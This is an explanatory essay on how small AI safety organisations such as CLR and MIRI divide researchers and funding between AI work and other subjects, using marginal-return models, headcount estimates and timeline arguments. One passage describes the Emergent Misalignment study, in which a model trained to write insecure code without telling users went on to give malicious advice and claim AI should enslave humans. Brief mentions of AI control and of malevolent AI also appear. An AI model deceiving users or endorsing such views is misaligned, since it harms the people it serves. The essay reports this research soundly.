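# How small AI safety organisations divide their resources between AI and other research

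## Direct work, strategy research and non-AI research

AI safety research and policy work aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing great harm. Some of it is done in the companies that build the largest models, some in universities and governments, and a good deal in small independent organisations. These small organisations have missions that don't restrict them to one discipline. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in California, stated its mission in *Aligning advanced AI with human interests* as ensuring that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), in London, aims to prevent the worst outcomes advanced AI could cause. Staff at such organisations may run experiments on language models, but they may also conclude that their next hire should study the history of technology, moral philosophy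 or the psychology of tyrants.

The groups that face this choice are small. Of the roughly 70 technical groups listed in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), only eight have twenty or more people. The analysis estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents (part-time posts are counted as fractions of full-time ones), with some 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work. The headcounts are based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and guesses from each group's output, and readers objected that those for the large companies' teams looked too low.

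The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had about 10 full-time equivalents in 2020 and budgeted $1.83 million for 13.7 in 2021, or about $134,000 each, according to its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*. Its reserves covered about six and a half months. CLR hoped to have a research lead and at least two full-time researchers for each priority area, such as technical aspects of bargaining, malevolence, AI governance, and acausal trade (cooperation between agents that cannot affect one another). Staffing those four areas would take at least 12 researchers, more than CLR's entire staff at the time, including operations.

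An organisation's resources include money, computing time, managers' attention and reputation as well as researchers' hours. Some money comes with conditions. CLR, for example, had a separate grant fund of about $577,000 that it could not spend on its own running costs. Experiments on AI models need computing time and engineers, while philosophical research needs neither. CLR hired a research engineer in 2020 and began building shared tools for its machine-learning work. Its managers were also short of time. The director and the chief operating officer both left that year, and CLR decided against online workshops partly because nobody had the capacity to run them. It also considered founding a university institute, which would have more prestige and attract different researchers but give them less freedom in what they studied.

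Most of the debate about how to make such choices took place within effective altruism. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson quote the movement's usual slogan in an essay on research priorities: "figuring out how to do the most good, and then doing it." Its members compare causes by what another dollar or year of work would achieve in each, and they supplied much of the debate's vocabulary. *Transformative AI* means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. *AI timelines* are estimates of how many years remain until it arrives. Estimates vary widely, even for narrower milestones. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) collected dates from the heads of large AI companies for the full automation of AI research, ranging from mid-2027 to 2035.

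An *existential risk* is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its chance of a good future. An *s-risk* is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, such suffering could come about through malevolence, by accident or during conflict. The two kinds of risk overlap, but an organisation that cares mostly about s-risks has more reason to study cruelty and threats than one that cares mostly about extinction.

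### Three kinds of research

*Direct technical work* is research on AI systems themselves, whether through experiments on models or theory about how such systems behave. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which CLR lists among its publications, is an example. Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure computer code without telling the user, and the model then gave malicious advice on unrelated matters and asserted that AI should enslave humans. *AI strategy research* is research on how AI will develop and what people should do about it, without work on the systems themselves. An example is Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year history of the future written at CLR in 2021. *Non-AI research* is research on any other subject that a safety organisation pursues because it expects the results to serve its mission. A university historian's study of shipbuilding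 would not count unless a safety organisation paid for it in the hope of learning something it could use.

Arb Research instead reserves "AI safety" for technical work meant to prevent future systems from having large unintended bad effects, and leaves out policy, strategy, misuse and the rights of AI systems. Rozendal and colleagues sort research by its role in a decision. Values research is about what to aim for, strategy research is about how best to reach a high-level goal, and tactics research is about how to carry out the plan. They also include informing research, which supplies facts about the world, and improvement research, which supplies better methods. They acknowledge that work will often not fit a single class. Their classes don't line up with the three definitions above, because a study's subject and its use can vary independently. For example, facts about bridges can inform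 a strategy for AI.

Labels for whole organisations are even less informative. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists CLR as a non-technical group with five staff, though CLR researchers co-authored *Emergent Misalignment* that same year.

### Four hard cases

The definitions depend on what the research studies, which is sometimes hard to identify. A workable test is to ask what the results apply to directly, before anyone extends them to AI by analogy.

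Some work in mathematical logic is done for the sake of future AI. Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of every hypothesis. MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), illustrates the problem with this assumption using a box that contains a very complicated machine, which drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone can know exactly how the machine works and still be unable to say where the ball will come out, because tracing the steps would take too long. An AI would be in that position nearly all the time, whenever it considered the effects of a plan or of running a program. MIRI's *Logical Induction* (2016) presents an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, such as that of arithmetic, and refines the probabilities over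 time. They are judged as if they were stock prices, by whether any trading strategy that a computer can carry out in polynomial time (roughly, without the running time exploding) could earn unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. None should be able to.

*Logical Induction* counts as direct technical work, though it is a borderline case. The definition includes theory, and the paper's theorems apply to a computable reasoner, which is an idealised AI. However, the result does not involve any existing AI system, and logicians had worked on probabilities for logical sentences since the 1950s. Nobody builds language models as logical inductors, so applying the theorems to a language model requires a separate argument. The longer that argument has to be, the more the work resembles non-AI research.

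Research on the game theory of bargaining has to be classified project by project, because the same model can describe quite different players. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on avoiding conflict between AI systems, draws on international relations and behavioural economics as well as machine learning. A discussion of the agenda's opening sections, which appeared under the name of the Effective Altruism Foundation, CLR's former parent body, uses the example of war. A state that is growing stronger may be unable to promise credibly that it will keep to a peace settlement later, so its weakening rival attacks now. Applied to states, this model is non-AI research. In Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), the players submit computer programs that read each other's source code before choosing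 a move. This is possible for software but not for states, so the theory is already about machines. Jesse Clifton and Maxime Riché went further in 2020 and did direct technical work, building learning algorithms that cooperated with copies of themselves in two simulated dilemmas and punished opponents who defected.

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the small research group AI Impacts, uses historical records on ship sizes, bridge spans, cotton gins and other technologies to measure how many years ahead of the earlier trend each advance arrived. Only two of the case studies, on chess programs and image recognition, concern AI. But the project's stated motive is to learn whether AI will progress abruptly, and so which research and interventions are best now. It is therefore non-AI research in the service of AI strategy. A group that counts its staff by subject should decide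 in advance how to classify such a project, to avoid counting the same person twice.

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) starts from Hitler, Mao and Stalin and from the Dark Tetrad of personality traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism). Its main proposals concern people, and include developing tests of malevolence that a clever liar cannot fool, for use in screening heads of government and chief executives. This is non-AI research, though two passages concern AI. The first is about alignment methods that rely on human feedback, which give whoever supplies the feedback great influence over the result. The second is about training processes in which AI agents compete. Psychopathy and sadism evolved in some humans, so they presumably brought some advantage, and competitive training could favour similar behaviour in AI. CLR's plans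 for 2021 included technical work on how a preference for creating suffering might arise in AI, and by 2026 it had an empirical research agenda called *Preventing Malevolent AI*.

### What non-AI research is for

Non-AI research can serve four purposes, and an organisation has to defend each of them differently.

Research on subjects other than AI can supply evidence about AI. AI Impacts treats the frequency of past jumps in technological progress as a baseline, which anyone can then adjust using facts about AI in particular. To justify spending resources on such research, an organisation has to show that the other subject resembles AI in the relevant respect, that studying AI directly would not answer the question with fewer resources, and that some decision depends on the answer. Even a sound finding about the history of bridges has little value to a safety group if it would not change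 a decision such as whom to hire.

Non-AI research can also produce a tool for AI safety work, such as a theorem, a statistical method or a theory of bargaining. Resemblance to AI matters less here, since a method can be useful wherever its assumptions hold. The difficulty is showing that safety researchers need the tool and will not get it from someone else. Soares and Fallenstein called program verification, the mathematical checking of software, "absolutely crucial" to very reliable programs, but left it out of MIRI's agenda because an active community was already working on it. Many tools already exist, so safety organisations can use them without doing the research that produced them. In 2026, June Hunter and colleagues at CLR studied how training one tendency into a language model changes its other tendencies. They used factor analysis, long a standard method in personality psychology,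 and found three clusters of traits that accounted for about half the variance.

A third purpose is to reach the organisation's goal by another route, and this is the main case for the work on dictators. Althaus and Baumann argue that a malevolent ruler with advanced technology could establish permanent rule over the world, which would be both an existential risk and an s-risk. Keeping such people from power would lower the risk even if AI researchers learned nothing from the psychology. But the work is justified only if another researcher on malevolence would reduce the danger more than another researcher on AI, and if an AI safety organisation is the right employer. The evidence on the first point is thin. Althaus and Baumann describe the evidence linking malevolent leaders to broader risk factors, such as great-power war, as fairly weak, and they note that many people already work on promoting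 democracy, one of the obvious remedies.

Finally, non-AI research can be a check on the goal. Much of what CLR's predecessor published was ethics, on questions such as whether any amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering. Such research is worthwhile if it has a real chance of showing that the organisation has the wrong goal, and if the organisation would then change course. The chance need not be large, because a new goal would affect all the work done towards the old one. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), by Sylvester Kollin and three colleagues and also on CLR's list, starts from the worry that nobody can form non-arbitrary probabilities for the distant effects of an action. It develops ways of setting aside the effects about which one is clueless, and concludes that for altruists this favours helping in the near term over trying to shape the far future. That conclusion challenges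 CLR's focus on the long term. Rozendal and colleagues hold that strategy research makes most sense once a community roughly knows what it wants and further reflection is unlikely to change that much. Work like Kollin's helps in judging whether that condition is met.

Projects on the same subject can serve different purposes. On the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, which lists 144 outputs from 2009 to 2026, *Bracketing Cluelessness* is filed under decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. The same category includes direct technical work such as *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), in which James Bell and colleagues proved what certain learning algorithms can and cannot settle on when their surroundings respond to predictions of what they will do. In *Winning isn't enough* (2024), Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni say they care about norms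 of rationality both because they want to understand how powerful AI systems might behave and because they need to decide what to do themselves under great uncertainty about the long-term future. Projects in the ethics category also vary in purpose. Oesterheld's *Moral realism and AI alignment* (2018), for example, is about how beliefs on the nature of morality should affect the design of AI.

A manager who is told that the next hire should be "a decision theorist" or "a psychologist" still needs to know whether the research is meant to provide evidence about AI or to bring direct benefits. The objection that Stalin's character reveals little about neural networks is fair if a study of him is meant as evidence about AI, but irrelevant if the study is meant to help keep similar people out of office. It is also a mistake for a project's supporters to switch between these two defences whenever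 one looks weak. Several modest benefits can add up to a good case, but only if someone estimates each of them and compares the total with what the same researcher would achieve on AI.

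## Dividing a fixed budget between subjects

An organisation with twelve researchers, some studying AI and others the history of technology, can ask how much good one more researcher would do in each subject. Economists call this the *marginal return*, the good done by the next researcher or dollar rather than the average so far. If another researcher would do more good on AI than the newest historian does on the history of technology, the organisation should move the historian's post to AI. Each move usually narrows the gap, because researchers tend to take up the most useful work in a subject first. The organisation stops when the two marginal returns are equal or when it has no history posts left to move.

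The average good done per researcher can be a misleading guide to where one more researcher would add the most. Even if AI safety research has done far more good per person than work on any other subject, its 1,001st researcher may add less than the 21st in a subject that almost nobody studies.

### How fast returns fall

To apply the rule, an organisation must know how quickly returns fall as people join a subject. In a series of essays written around 2014 for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a "law of logarithmic returns". Under this law, each doubling of resources in a field with many different problems brings roughly the same benefit, so going from 10 people to 20 achieves about as much as going from 100 to 200. The next person's contribution is then inversely proportional to the amount of work already in the field.

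Cotton-Barratt assumes that the difficulty of research problems varies over several orders of magnitude, with about as many problems at each level, and that hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones. Ten easy problems might take one unit of work each, the next ten might take ten units each, and the ten after that a hundred. Each batch brings the same benefit as the one before but takes ten times the effort. He found roughly this pattern whether researchers picked the best-value problems first, picked the easiest first, or worked on everything in parallel. The fit was imperfect in the parallel case. With 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, raising total investment from 200 units to 1,000 cut the marginal return to about a quarter, whereas exactly logarithmic returns would have cut it to a fifth.

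A similar result holds for a single problem of unknown difficulty. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, the first essay in the series, argues that someone who doesn't know even the scale of the difficulty should not favour any scale over another. In a simple version, each doubling of the work done is equally likely to solve the problem, up to some limit. The chance that one more unit of work solves it is then a constant divided by the work already done. Cotton-Barratt noticed that multiplying this chance by the value of a solution gives three factors that the charity evaluator GiveWell and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours already used informally to compare causes. These are the problem's scale, its tractability (how easy it is to make progress on) and its *neglectedness* (how little work it already receives).

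Some historical evidence supports the law. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries had accumulated at a steady rate while resources for science grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict. New drug approvals in the United States followed the same pattern. But Cotton-Barratt expects the law to fail at the very beginning and end of a field. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number. The relation was logarithmic in mature fields but closer to a square root in young ones. With square-root returns, doubling the staff lowers the next person's contribution by about 30%, rather than by half. Many of the subjects a safety organisation might open up are young, so a logarithmic formula may understate what the fifth or tenth person would add. Some work doesn't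 have diminishing returns. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of paying people to haul away a pile of rubbish, where each load costs about the same.

### A worked example

Let A be the number of people already working on AI safety and B the number already working on some other subject. The organisation adds x people to AI and y to the other subject. If returns are logarithmic in both, the total value is

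V = a·ln(A + x) + b·ln(B + y)

The constants a and b measure how much a given proportional increase in each kind of work is worth. They can come from rough estimates. Suppose solving the AI problem is worth 100 units, and there is a 50% chance of solving it before total work has grown 150-fold. The natural logarithm of 150 is about 5, so a = 100 × 0.5 / 5 = 10. If the odds are the same for the other subject but a solution is worth only 3 units, b = 0.3.

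The next person adds a/(A + x) on AI and b/(B + y) on the other subject. For an organisation with N researchers, the two are equal when

y = (b(A + N) − aB) / (a + b)

If the answer is negative, nobody should work on the other subject, and if it is above N, everybody should. The table uses invented numbers: 12 researchers, a = 10, A = 1,000 and b = 0.3. The last column compares the best split with putting all 12 researchers on AI.

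| People already in the other subject (B) | Organisation's staff on it | Staff on AI | Gain over all twelve on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 0 | 98% |
| 20 | 10 | 2 | 19% |
| 25 | 5 | 7 | 4% |
| 28 | 2 | 10 | 1% |
| 40 | 0 | 12 | none |

If 20 people already work on the small subject, about ten of the twelve should join them. If 40 already do, all twelve should work on AI, even though AI safety still has 25 times as many people.

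Adding all twelve of the organisation's people to the 1,000 already working on AI safety would lower the marginal return there by only about 1%, so that return stays almost fixed at about 0.01 units per person. The organisation should add people to the other subject until about 30 people work on it, after which another person would do more good on AI. The best number of staff to assign to the other subject therefore falls from twelve to zero as B, the number of people already working on it, rises from 18 to just over 30. This range is narrow because the organisation is small.

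Choosing the wrong extreme loses much more than rounding to the nearest one. With B = 20, putting all twelve on the small subject comes within half a percent of the best possible result, while putting all twelve on AI falls about 16% short. With B = 40, an even split achieves about 15% less than concentrating on AI.

### The field's best split and the organisation's

If someone could assign all 1,032 people in the example (with B = 20), the best division would be quite different. The small subject would get a share of b/(a + b), which is about 3%, or 30 people. An organisation of twelve that copied this share would assign a third of one researcher to the small subject. The field gets closer to its best split if a few organisations specialise in the small subject and the rest ignore it.

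Specialising requires some coordination. If three twelve-person organisations each see 20 people working on the small subject and each send ten more, the subject ends up with 50 people. The next person there then adds 0.006, against 0.01 on AI, so about 20 of the 30 newcomers should have stayed where they were. Each organisation calculated correctly from what it knew, but none knew the others' plans.

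Philosophers of science have studied the same problem under the name "the division of cognitive labour". In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule, using either X-ray crystallography or models built by guesswork. Everyone agrees that an individual is more likely to succeed with X-rays, so every chemist uses them, and none has found the structure yet. The community would have done better with a few model-builders. Kitcher's historical example is continental drift, which a few geologists such as Alexander du Toit kept developing in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move continents. Kitcher thinks science was better off for having these geologists, even if each was backing the weaker theory on the evidence of the time.

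He also gives a formula. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that each method would succeed with unlimited staff, and suppose that n workers achieve a fraction 1 − e^(−kn) of that chance, where k measures how quickly the method responds to effort. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed. The best number of workers for the better method is then

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

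With twelve workers, k = 0.2, and chances of 60% and 20%, the formula gives 8.75, so nine should use the better method and three the worse one. The chance that someone finds the structure is then about 59%, compared with 55% if all twelve use the better method. The community should divide whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN, which happens when its workforce is large enough or the methods are close enough in promise.

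In Kitcher's model, N is everyone working on the problem, so his result supports having dissenters somewhere in the field, but not necessarily within each organisation. An organisation can reasonably put all its staff on an approach that most researchers rate lower, provided that the majority approach already has plenty of people.

Incentives determine whether such a mixture arises without a central planner. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) note in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* that in models by Kitcher and Michael Strevens, self-interested scientists can end up well distributed across methods under certain assumptions. A scientist who wants credit has a reason to leave a crowded method for one with fewer rivals. Small safety organisations depend more on funders than on scientific credit, so they have an incentive to study neglected subjects only if funders pay for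 that work.

Weisberg and Muldoon built a simulation in which scientists know only what they and their neighbours have found. Research approaches are points on a landscape, and a point's height represents the importance of what that approach would reveal. "Followers" prefer approaches that others have already tried, and "mavericks" avoid them. Communities of only followers did worse than scientists who ignored one another, while communities of only mavericks did far better than either. In mixed communities, the mavericks also made the followers more productive. This is a reason for organisations to deliberately do what others don't, but it applies more strongly to unusual approaches to AI safety than to subjects outside it. Each landscape covers one topic about as broad as a specialist conference, and everyone on it agrees about which findings are important, whereas supporters and critics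 of non-AI research usually disagree about that.

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, made the practical version of this argument to effective altruists. In *How Can We Best Work Together As a Community?* (2017), he argued that people who think of themselves as acting alone overlook coordination, and that specialisation and shared knowledge are more valuable within a community. In 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism*, he described a portfolio of effort. People with different views about how to improve the long-term future mostly agree that each kind of work should get some resources, but disagree about how much. On this view, an organisation should first identify what the whole portfolio lacks, then ask whether it is well placed to supply it. A manager who makes one organisation's staff as varied as the ideal portfolio misapplies the argument, which is about the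 community as a whole.

### How crowded AI safety is

The example's figure of 1,000 people for AI safety is close to the 2025 estimate of 1,100 full-time equivalents. Adding up the groups listed under each heading in that count gives about 120 people in interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), 100 in evaluations (testing models for dangerous abilities and tendencies) and 80 in the safety of language models. AI control (getting useful work safely out of models that may be hostile) and research on aligning several AI agents at once have about ten people each. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory that MIRI worked on, has about eight. Among non-technical fields, governance has about 220 people and advocacy 80. These figures are rough, partly because each organisation appears under a single heading whatever its staff do.

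Other estimates differ widely because they define safety work differently. Arb Research estimated that more than 500 people work "in some sense" on iterative alignment alone, which means adjusting a model's behaviour during and after training. Most of them are in the large companies' post-training teams, whose work also improves the products. Arb also found that safety teams were less than 5% of staff at each of the five large companies it compared, and less than 1% at one. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that everyone who focuses on safety at AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. The choice of definition can decide the split, since in the example with B = 40, raising A from 1,000 to 1,500 moves five of the twelve researchers from AI to the other subject.

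Funding has grown much faster than headcount. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from the online grantmaking platform Manifund, covers thirteen funders. Their figures add up to about $566 million given in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026, with some double counting where one funder gives through another. More than half of the 2026 total is from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and building up the field at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion on course for 2026. Technical headcount grew by about 21% a year between 2010 and 2025.

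At CLR's 2021 cost of about $134,000 per person, $1.85 billion would pay nearly 14,000 people for a year, more than twelve times the 2025 headcount. The comparison is crude, since many grants cover several years and some pay for computing time or higher salaries. Still, it fits Coefficient Giving's view that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Funding for AI safety is growing faster than the number of researchers, so a small organisation's staff time is now harder to replace than its money.

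Growth of this kind makes other subjects relatively more neglected. If AI safety grew to 3,000 people while the other subject stayed at 40 and a stayed at 10, the best allocation under the formula would switch to putting all twelve researchers on the other subject. If a also tripled, perhaps because transformative AI turned out to be closer than expected, the two changes would cancel out and all twelve should stay on AI. The best division therefore depends on both the number of researchers in each subject and the value of a.

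Michael Dickens, who reviewed parts of the field for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, relied heavily on neglectedness. The report's summary estimates that turning safety ideas into law and company practice gets less than a tenth as much funding as research, and that work on making AI go well for animals gets less than 5% of AI safety resources. Dickens supposes a 20% chance that an AI aligned with human interests would not be good for animals. Work on this problem gets much less than 20% as much funding as AI safety, and cost-effectiveness may fall in proportion to the amount already invested, so he concludes that extra money would do more good there. The assumption about cost-effectiveness is the logarithmic formula. Comparing the 20% chance with the share of funding treats the two problems as about equally bad and equally tractable, which implicitly fixes the ratio of b to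 a. Dickens calls this an extremely basic case, and he did not seriously try to measure how much work goes into technical and policy research.

Neglectedness also favours small subjects within AI safety. If an organisation could hire the eleventh person in multi-agent safety, it should compare a proposal to hire a historian with that option, not with the average AI safety researcher or the 121st person in interpretability. If multi-agent safety had the same b as the historian's subject and half as many people, the next researcher in it would add about twice as much as the historian. But small subfields can fill up quickly. In 2026, Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which has about ten people and does much of the work on AI control.

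The number of people already working on a subject is even harder to estimate outside AI. Thousands of historians study technology, but very few of them ask how often progress jumps ahead of its trend. Whether a project looks neglected depends almost entirely on whether B counts only those few or all of the historians. B should include everyone whose work would produce the needed result or a good part of it, whatever their motive.

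A subject's age also matters, because Cotton-Barratt's formula divides by all the work done so far, not by the current headcount. Twenty people working for fifty years have put in 1,000 person-years, while a field of 1,000 people that has grown by 21% a year has put in about 5,800. The older subject therefore has a fiftieth of the headcount but about a sixth of the accumulated work. The next researcher in the older subject is likely to find the easy parts already done.

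The formula also assumes that the organisation's choice doesn't change other people's plans. Cotton-Barratt assumes this for convenience and says it could be wrong in either direction, since new work can attract others to a subject or persuade them that they are no longer needed. The effect may be large where B is 20 and the organisation would add ten. The Center on Long-Term Risk said its 2020 essay on malevolent leaders had created a new cause area for the Center and others. A study is worth more than its marginal return suggests if it brings in people who would otherwise have done less useful work, but if they come from AI safety, the loss of their work there offsets some of the gain.

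### Staff who cannot easily change subject

The formula treats researchers as interchangeable, but they are not. Cotton-Barratt remarks that labour is less flexible than money. In the example with B = 40, all twelve researchers should work on AI. But suppose the organisation already employs twelve moral philosophers who would be half as productive on AI as a new specialist. Moving one of them to AI would gain 0.005 and lose about 0.006, so all twelve should stay where they are. The next hire should still be an AI specialist, who would add 0.01. The organisation would therefore move to AI gradually, as it replaced people who left.

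*Comparative advantage* is what someone does best relative to their own alternatives and other people's. Suppose an engineer would produce 10 units of value on AI or 4 on history, and a philosopher would produce 4 on AI or 3 on history. The engineer is better at both. But if the organisation needs one person on each, it gets 13 units with the engineer on AI and the philosopher on history, and only 8 the other way round. The philosopher's comparative advantage is in history because the philosopher would produce only one unit less there than on AI, while the engineer would produce six less.

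Organisations also have comparative advantages. Large AI companies have computing power and access to their own models that a small charity can't match, but a charity can more easily pay someone to spend two years on a question with no product at the end. This favours non-AI research only if that is what the charity would otherwise do best, and the charity may have a similar advantage in AI work that companies find unprofitable or embarrassing. A group with several good decision theorists and no engineers also has to decide how permanent that mix of skills is. MIRI treated the ability to attract particular researchers as one reason to concentrate its work, and an organisation that hires for its current strengths will tend to make them permanent.

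### Disagreement about the value of each subject

The split depends only on the ratio of b to a, but it is very sensitive to that ratio. With B = 20 and a = 10, nobody should work on the other subject if b is below about 0.2, and everyone should if b is above 0.32. Estimates of the value of research are much less precise than that. Cotton-Barratt thought that his modelling assumptions alone would usually introduce errors of up to a factor of two or three. So an organisation cannot calculate that it should put, for example, seven people on AI and five on history. The calculation can show that one subject is ahead by a factor of ten, which would be enough to decide, or that the two are close, in which case the organisation should decide on other grounds.

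The errors may also be biased in one direction. The Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, an interview with Cotton-Barratt, describes a model by Max Dalton of how money and people turn into progress on AI safety. The model worked best for technical projects, where results are easier to track, and less well for strategy and ethics, whose benefits might be vital but were hard to quantify. A manager who counts only what can be measured will set b too low for most non-AI research. But enthusiasts can set it too high for subjects whose results nobody can check.

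The formula gives little support to diversification as a reason for the even split that colleagues often settle on when they disagree. Suppose half the staff think b is 0.15 and the other half think it is 0.6, with B = 20. If both views are equally credible, the expected value of the other subject depends on the average, 0.375, which means assigning all twelve researchers to that subject. Investors diversify because a large loss would hurt them more than an equally large gain would help. A charity with twelve researchers in a field of a thousand has less reason to diversify, since the world's total effort remains diversified whatever the charity does. Better reasons for an even split are that a small project may produce information that changes the larger decision, and that an organisation may lose half its staff if it overrules them.

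The Center on Long-Term Risk handled uncertainty about its priorities by making some decisions centrally and leaving others to individual researchers. In its plans for 2021, cooperation and conflict between AI systems remained the main priority. Malevolence came second, and work on it was explicitly meant to find out how it compared with existing priorities. Other areas, such as political polarisation, got no organised effort, but individual researchers could look into them if they seemed promising enough. This let researchers act on strong personal judgements without committing a whole team to each one.

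### The smallest team worth having

If returns are logarithmic, the first person in a subject is the most productive, but a lone researcher often has nobody to check their arguments or continue the work if they leave. An organisation like CLR, which wanted at least three researchers in each priority area, can't assign only one or two people to an area, even when that would be the ideal share.

In a second version of his model, Kitcher assumes that returns rise slowly at first, speed up once a method has a critical mass of workers, and level off when it has all it can use. If a method can use ten workers, five achieve half of what it can deliver, but two achieve only about a tenth. Kitcher finds that everyone should use the better method if fully staffing a method would take at least the whole workforce. If it would take less than half, there are enough people to pursue both fully. Whether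 a twelve-person organisation should divide may therefore depend more on whether five or six people can do serious work in each subject than on how promising the subjects are.

Organisations can directly test how many people a problem needs and how tractable it is. In November 2012 the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, brought four people together for a week to work on one mathematical problem about safe AI. According to its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the main purpose was to test ideas about the best team size and the problem's tractability. The participants judged their result to be worth one to three papers. The week was a cheap way to learn about both questions before hiring a team, although one good week does not establish that four is the right number.

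In the invented example, rounding a small share down to zero makes little difference. When B = 28, the formula assigns two people to the other subject, and assigning nobody instead reduces the organisation's achievement by less than 1%. Assigning three reduces it even less, if three people are enough for a working team. An organisation that still wants the work done can pay for it without creating a permanent team.

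### Grants, fellowships and spin-offs

A grant pays for research by someone who already has the skills and a place to work. In 2020, grantees of CLR's separate fund published on subjects far from machine learning. Kaj Sotala continued a series of essays on models of the mind as a collection of agents. Arif Ahmed published two articles in the philosophy journal *Mind* on evidential decision theory, the view that an act should be judged by what it is evidence for. The charity Wild Animal Initiative wrote about the long-term design of measures to help wild animals. CLR would have needed nine researchers to cover these three subjects itself, at its minimum of three per subject.

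An organisation that makes grants needs someone who can judge them. The Center on Long-Term Risk found its open application rounds "not to be very valuable so far", and concluded that it needed more in-house research on malevolence and on bargaining between AI systems before it could increase its grants in those areas. It planned to write technical papers on bargaining, partly as examples for grantees to follow. A safety organisation with no knowledge of a subject may therefore have to study it for some months before it can pay others to do so.

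A small organisation can also advise funders richer than itself. CLR staff advised a new non-profit, the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic), and planned to recommend grants for it to make. According to Manifund, Macroscopic plans to donate up to $100 million in 2026, mostly on its own initiative, and its interests include cooperation between AI systems, animal welfare, and "reason & democracy". A week spent persuading such a funder to support research on dictators may achieve more than a week spent doing the research.

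Fellowships let an organisation try out people for a few months and explore subjects that do not justify a permanent post. The Center on Long-Term Risk received 67 applications for its first summer fellowship in 2020 and made 11 offers, all of which were accepted. Nine fellows took part that year for three months each, a little over two person-years of research in total. The fellowship led directly to at least four hires and two grants. However, the same few senior people who lead the permanent teams also have to supervise the fellows.

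A spin-off makes sense when the work needs a full team but doesn't fit with the rest of the organisation. The Singularity Institute gave up two activities of this kind in 2012. It had spent most of its first twelve years building a movement, partly through the Singularity Summit conference and the website Less Wrong. It handed training in rational thinking to the Center for Applied Rationality, by then a separate organisation with its own fundraising. It sold the Summit to Singularity University and put most of the proceeds into a fund reserved for a research team on safe AI. The institute told its donors that a much larger share of the money it raised in 2013 would go to research. Its remaining staff could then concentrate on one subject while the training and the conference continued under other management.

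Teams can also split when both study AI. METR, which evaluates what advanced models can do, began as a team within the Alignment Research Center, a small group known for theoretical work, and became independent in 2023. By 2025 METR had about 31 people and the Alignment Research Center about four. Evaluations need engineers, computing time and working relations with AI companies, while theory needs few of these, so sharing a budget and management had limited benefits. In 2020 CLR similarly considered creating a separate machine-learning laboratory for research on several interacting AI systems, which it hoped would attract people who would not apply to CLR.

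Founders of an AI safety organisation can now get start-up money more easily than in 2012 or 2020. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a search for founders of new AI safety organisations. According to Manifund, its funding starts at $200,000, and it automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. A spin-off studying shipbuilding records or the personalities of dictators would have to argue that its work bears on those risks, or look elsewhere for money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly supports work on risks from AI, also ran three rounds in 2026 for climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement. Each offered $2 million to $4 million, while the fund's main round recommended about $63 million. An organisation may therefore find its AI work the easiest to spin off, and have to keep paying for its other research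 itself.

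## How AI timelines change the choice

The formula for dividing staff gives a research result the same value whenever it arrives. But safety researchers mostly hope to influence how people build and use transformative AI, so a result that comes after the transition to such AI loses much of its value. The nearer transformative AI is, the stronger the case against slow research.

Suppose transformative AI is equally likely to arrive at any moment, at a rate of h per year. A project that needs T years then finishes in time with probability e^(−hT). At h = 0.2 (roughly an 18% chance of arrival in any one year), a one-year project has an 82% chance of finishing in time and a five-year project has a 37% chance, a ratio of 2.2. At h = 0.05, the chances are 95% and 78%, a ratio of 1.2. These values of h are illustrative.

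Multiplying the value of each subject by the chance that its work produces results in time can completely change how an organisation should divide its staff. In the earlier example with 20 people already in the other subject, the organisation sent ten of its twelve researchers there. If work in that subject takes five years to produce results and work on AI takes one, the organisation should send only five researchers at h = 0.05 and none at h = 0.2.

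T runs until somebody acts on the result, so it includes the time needed to publish and persuade. T depends more on the project than on its subject. At h = 0.2, a six-month study of how often past technologies jumped ahead of their trend has a 90% chance of being in time, while a five-year programme in the mathematics of ideal agents, which counts as direct technical work, has a 37% chance. A manager who worries about short timelines should therefore consider a project's length before its subject.

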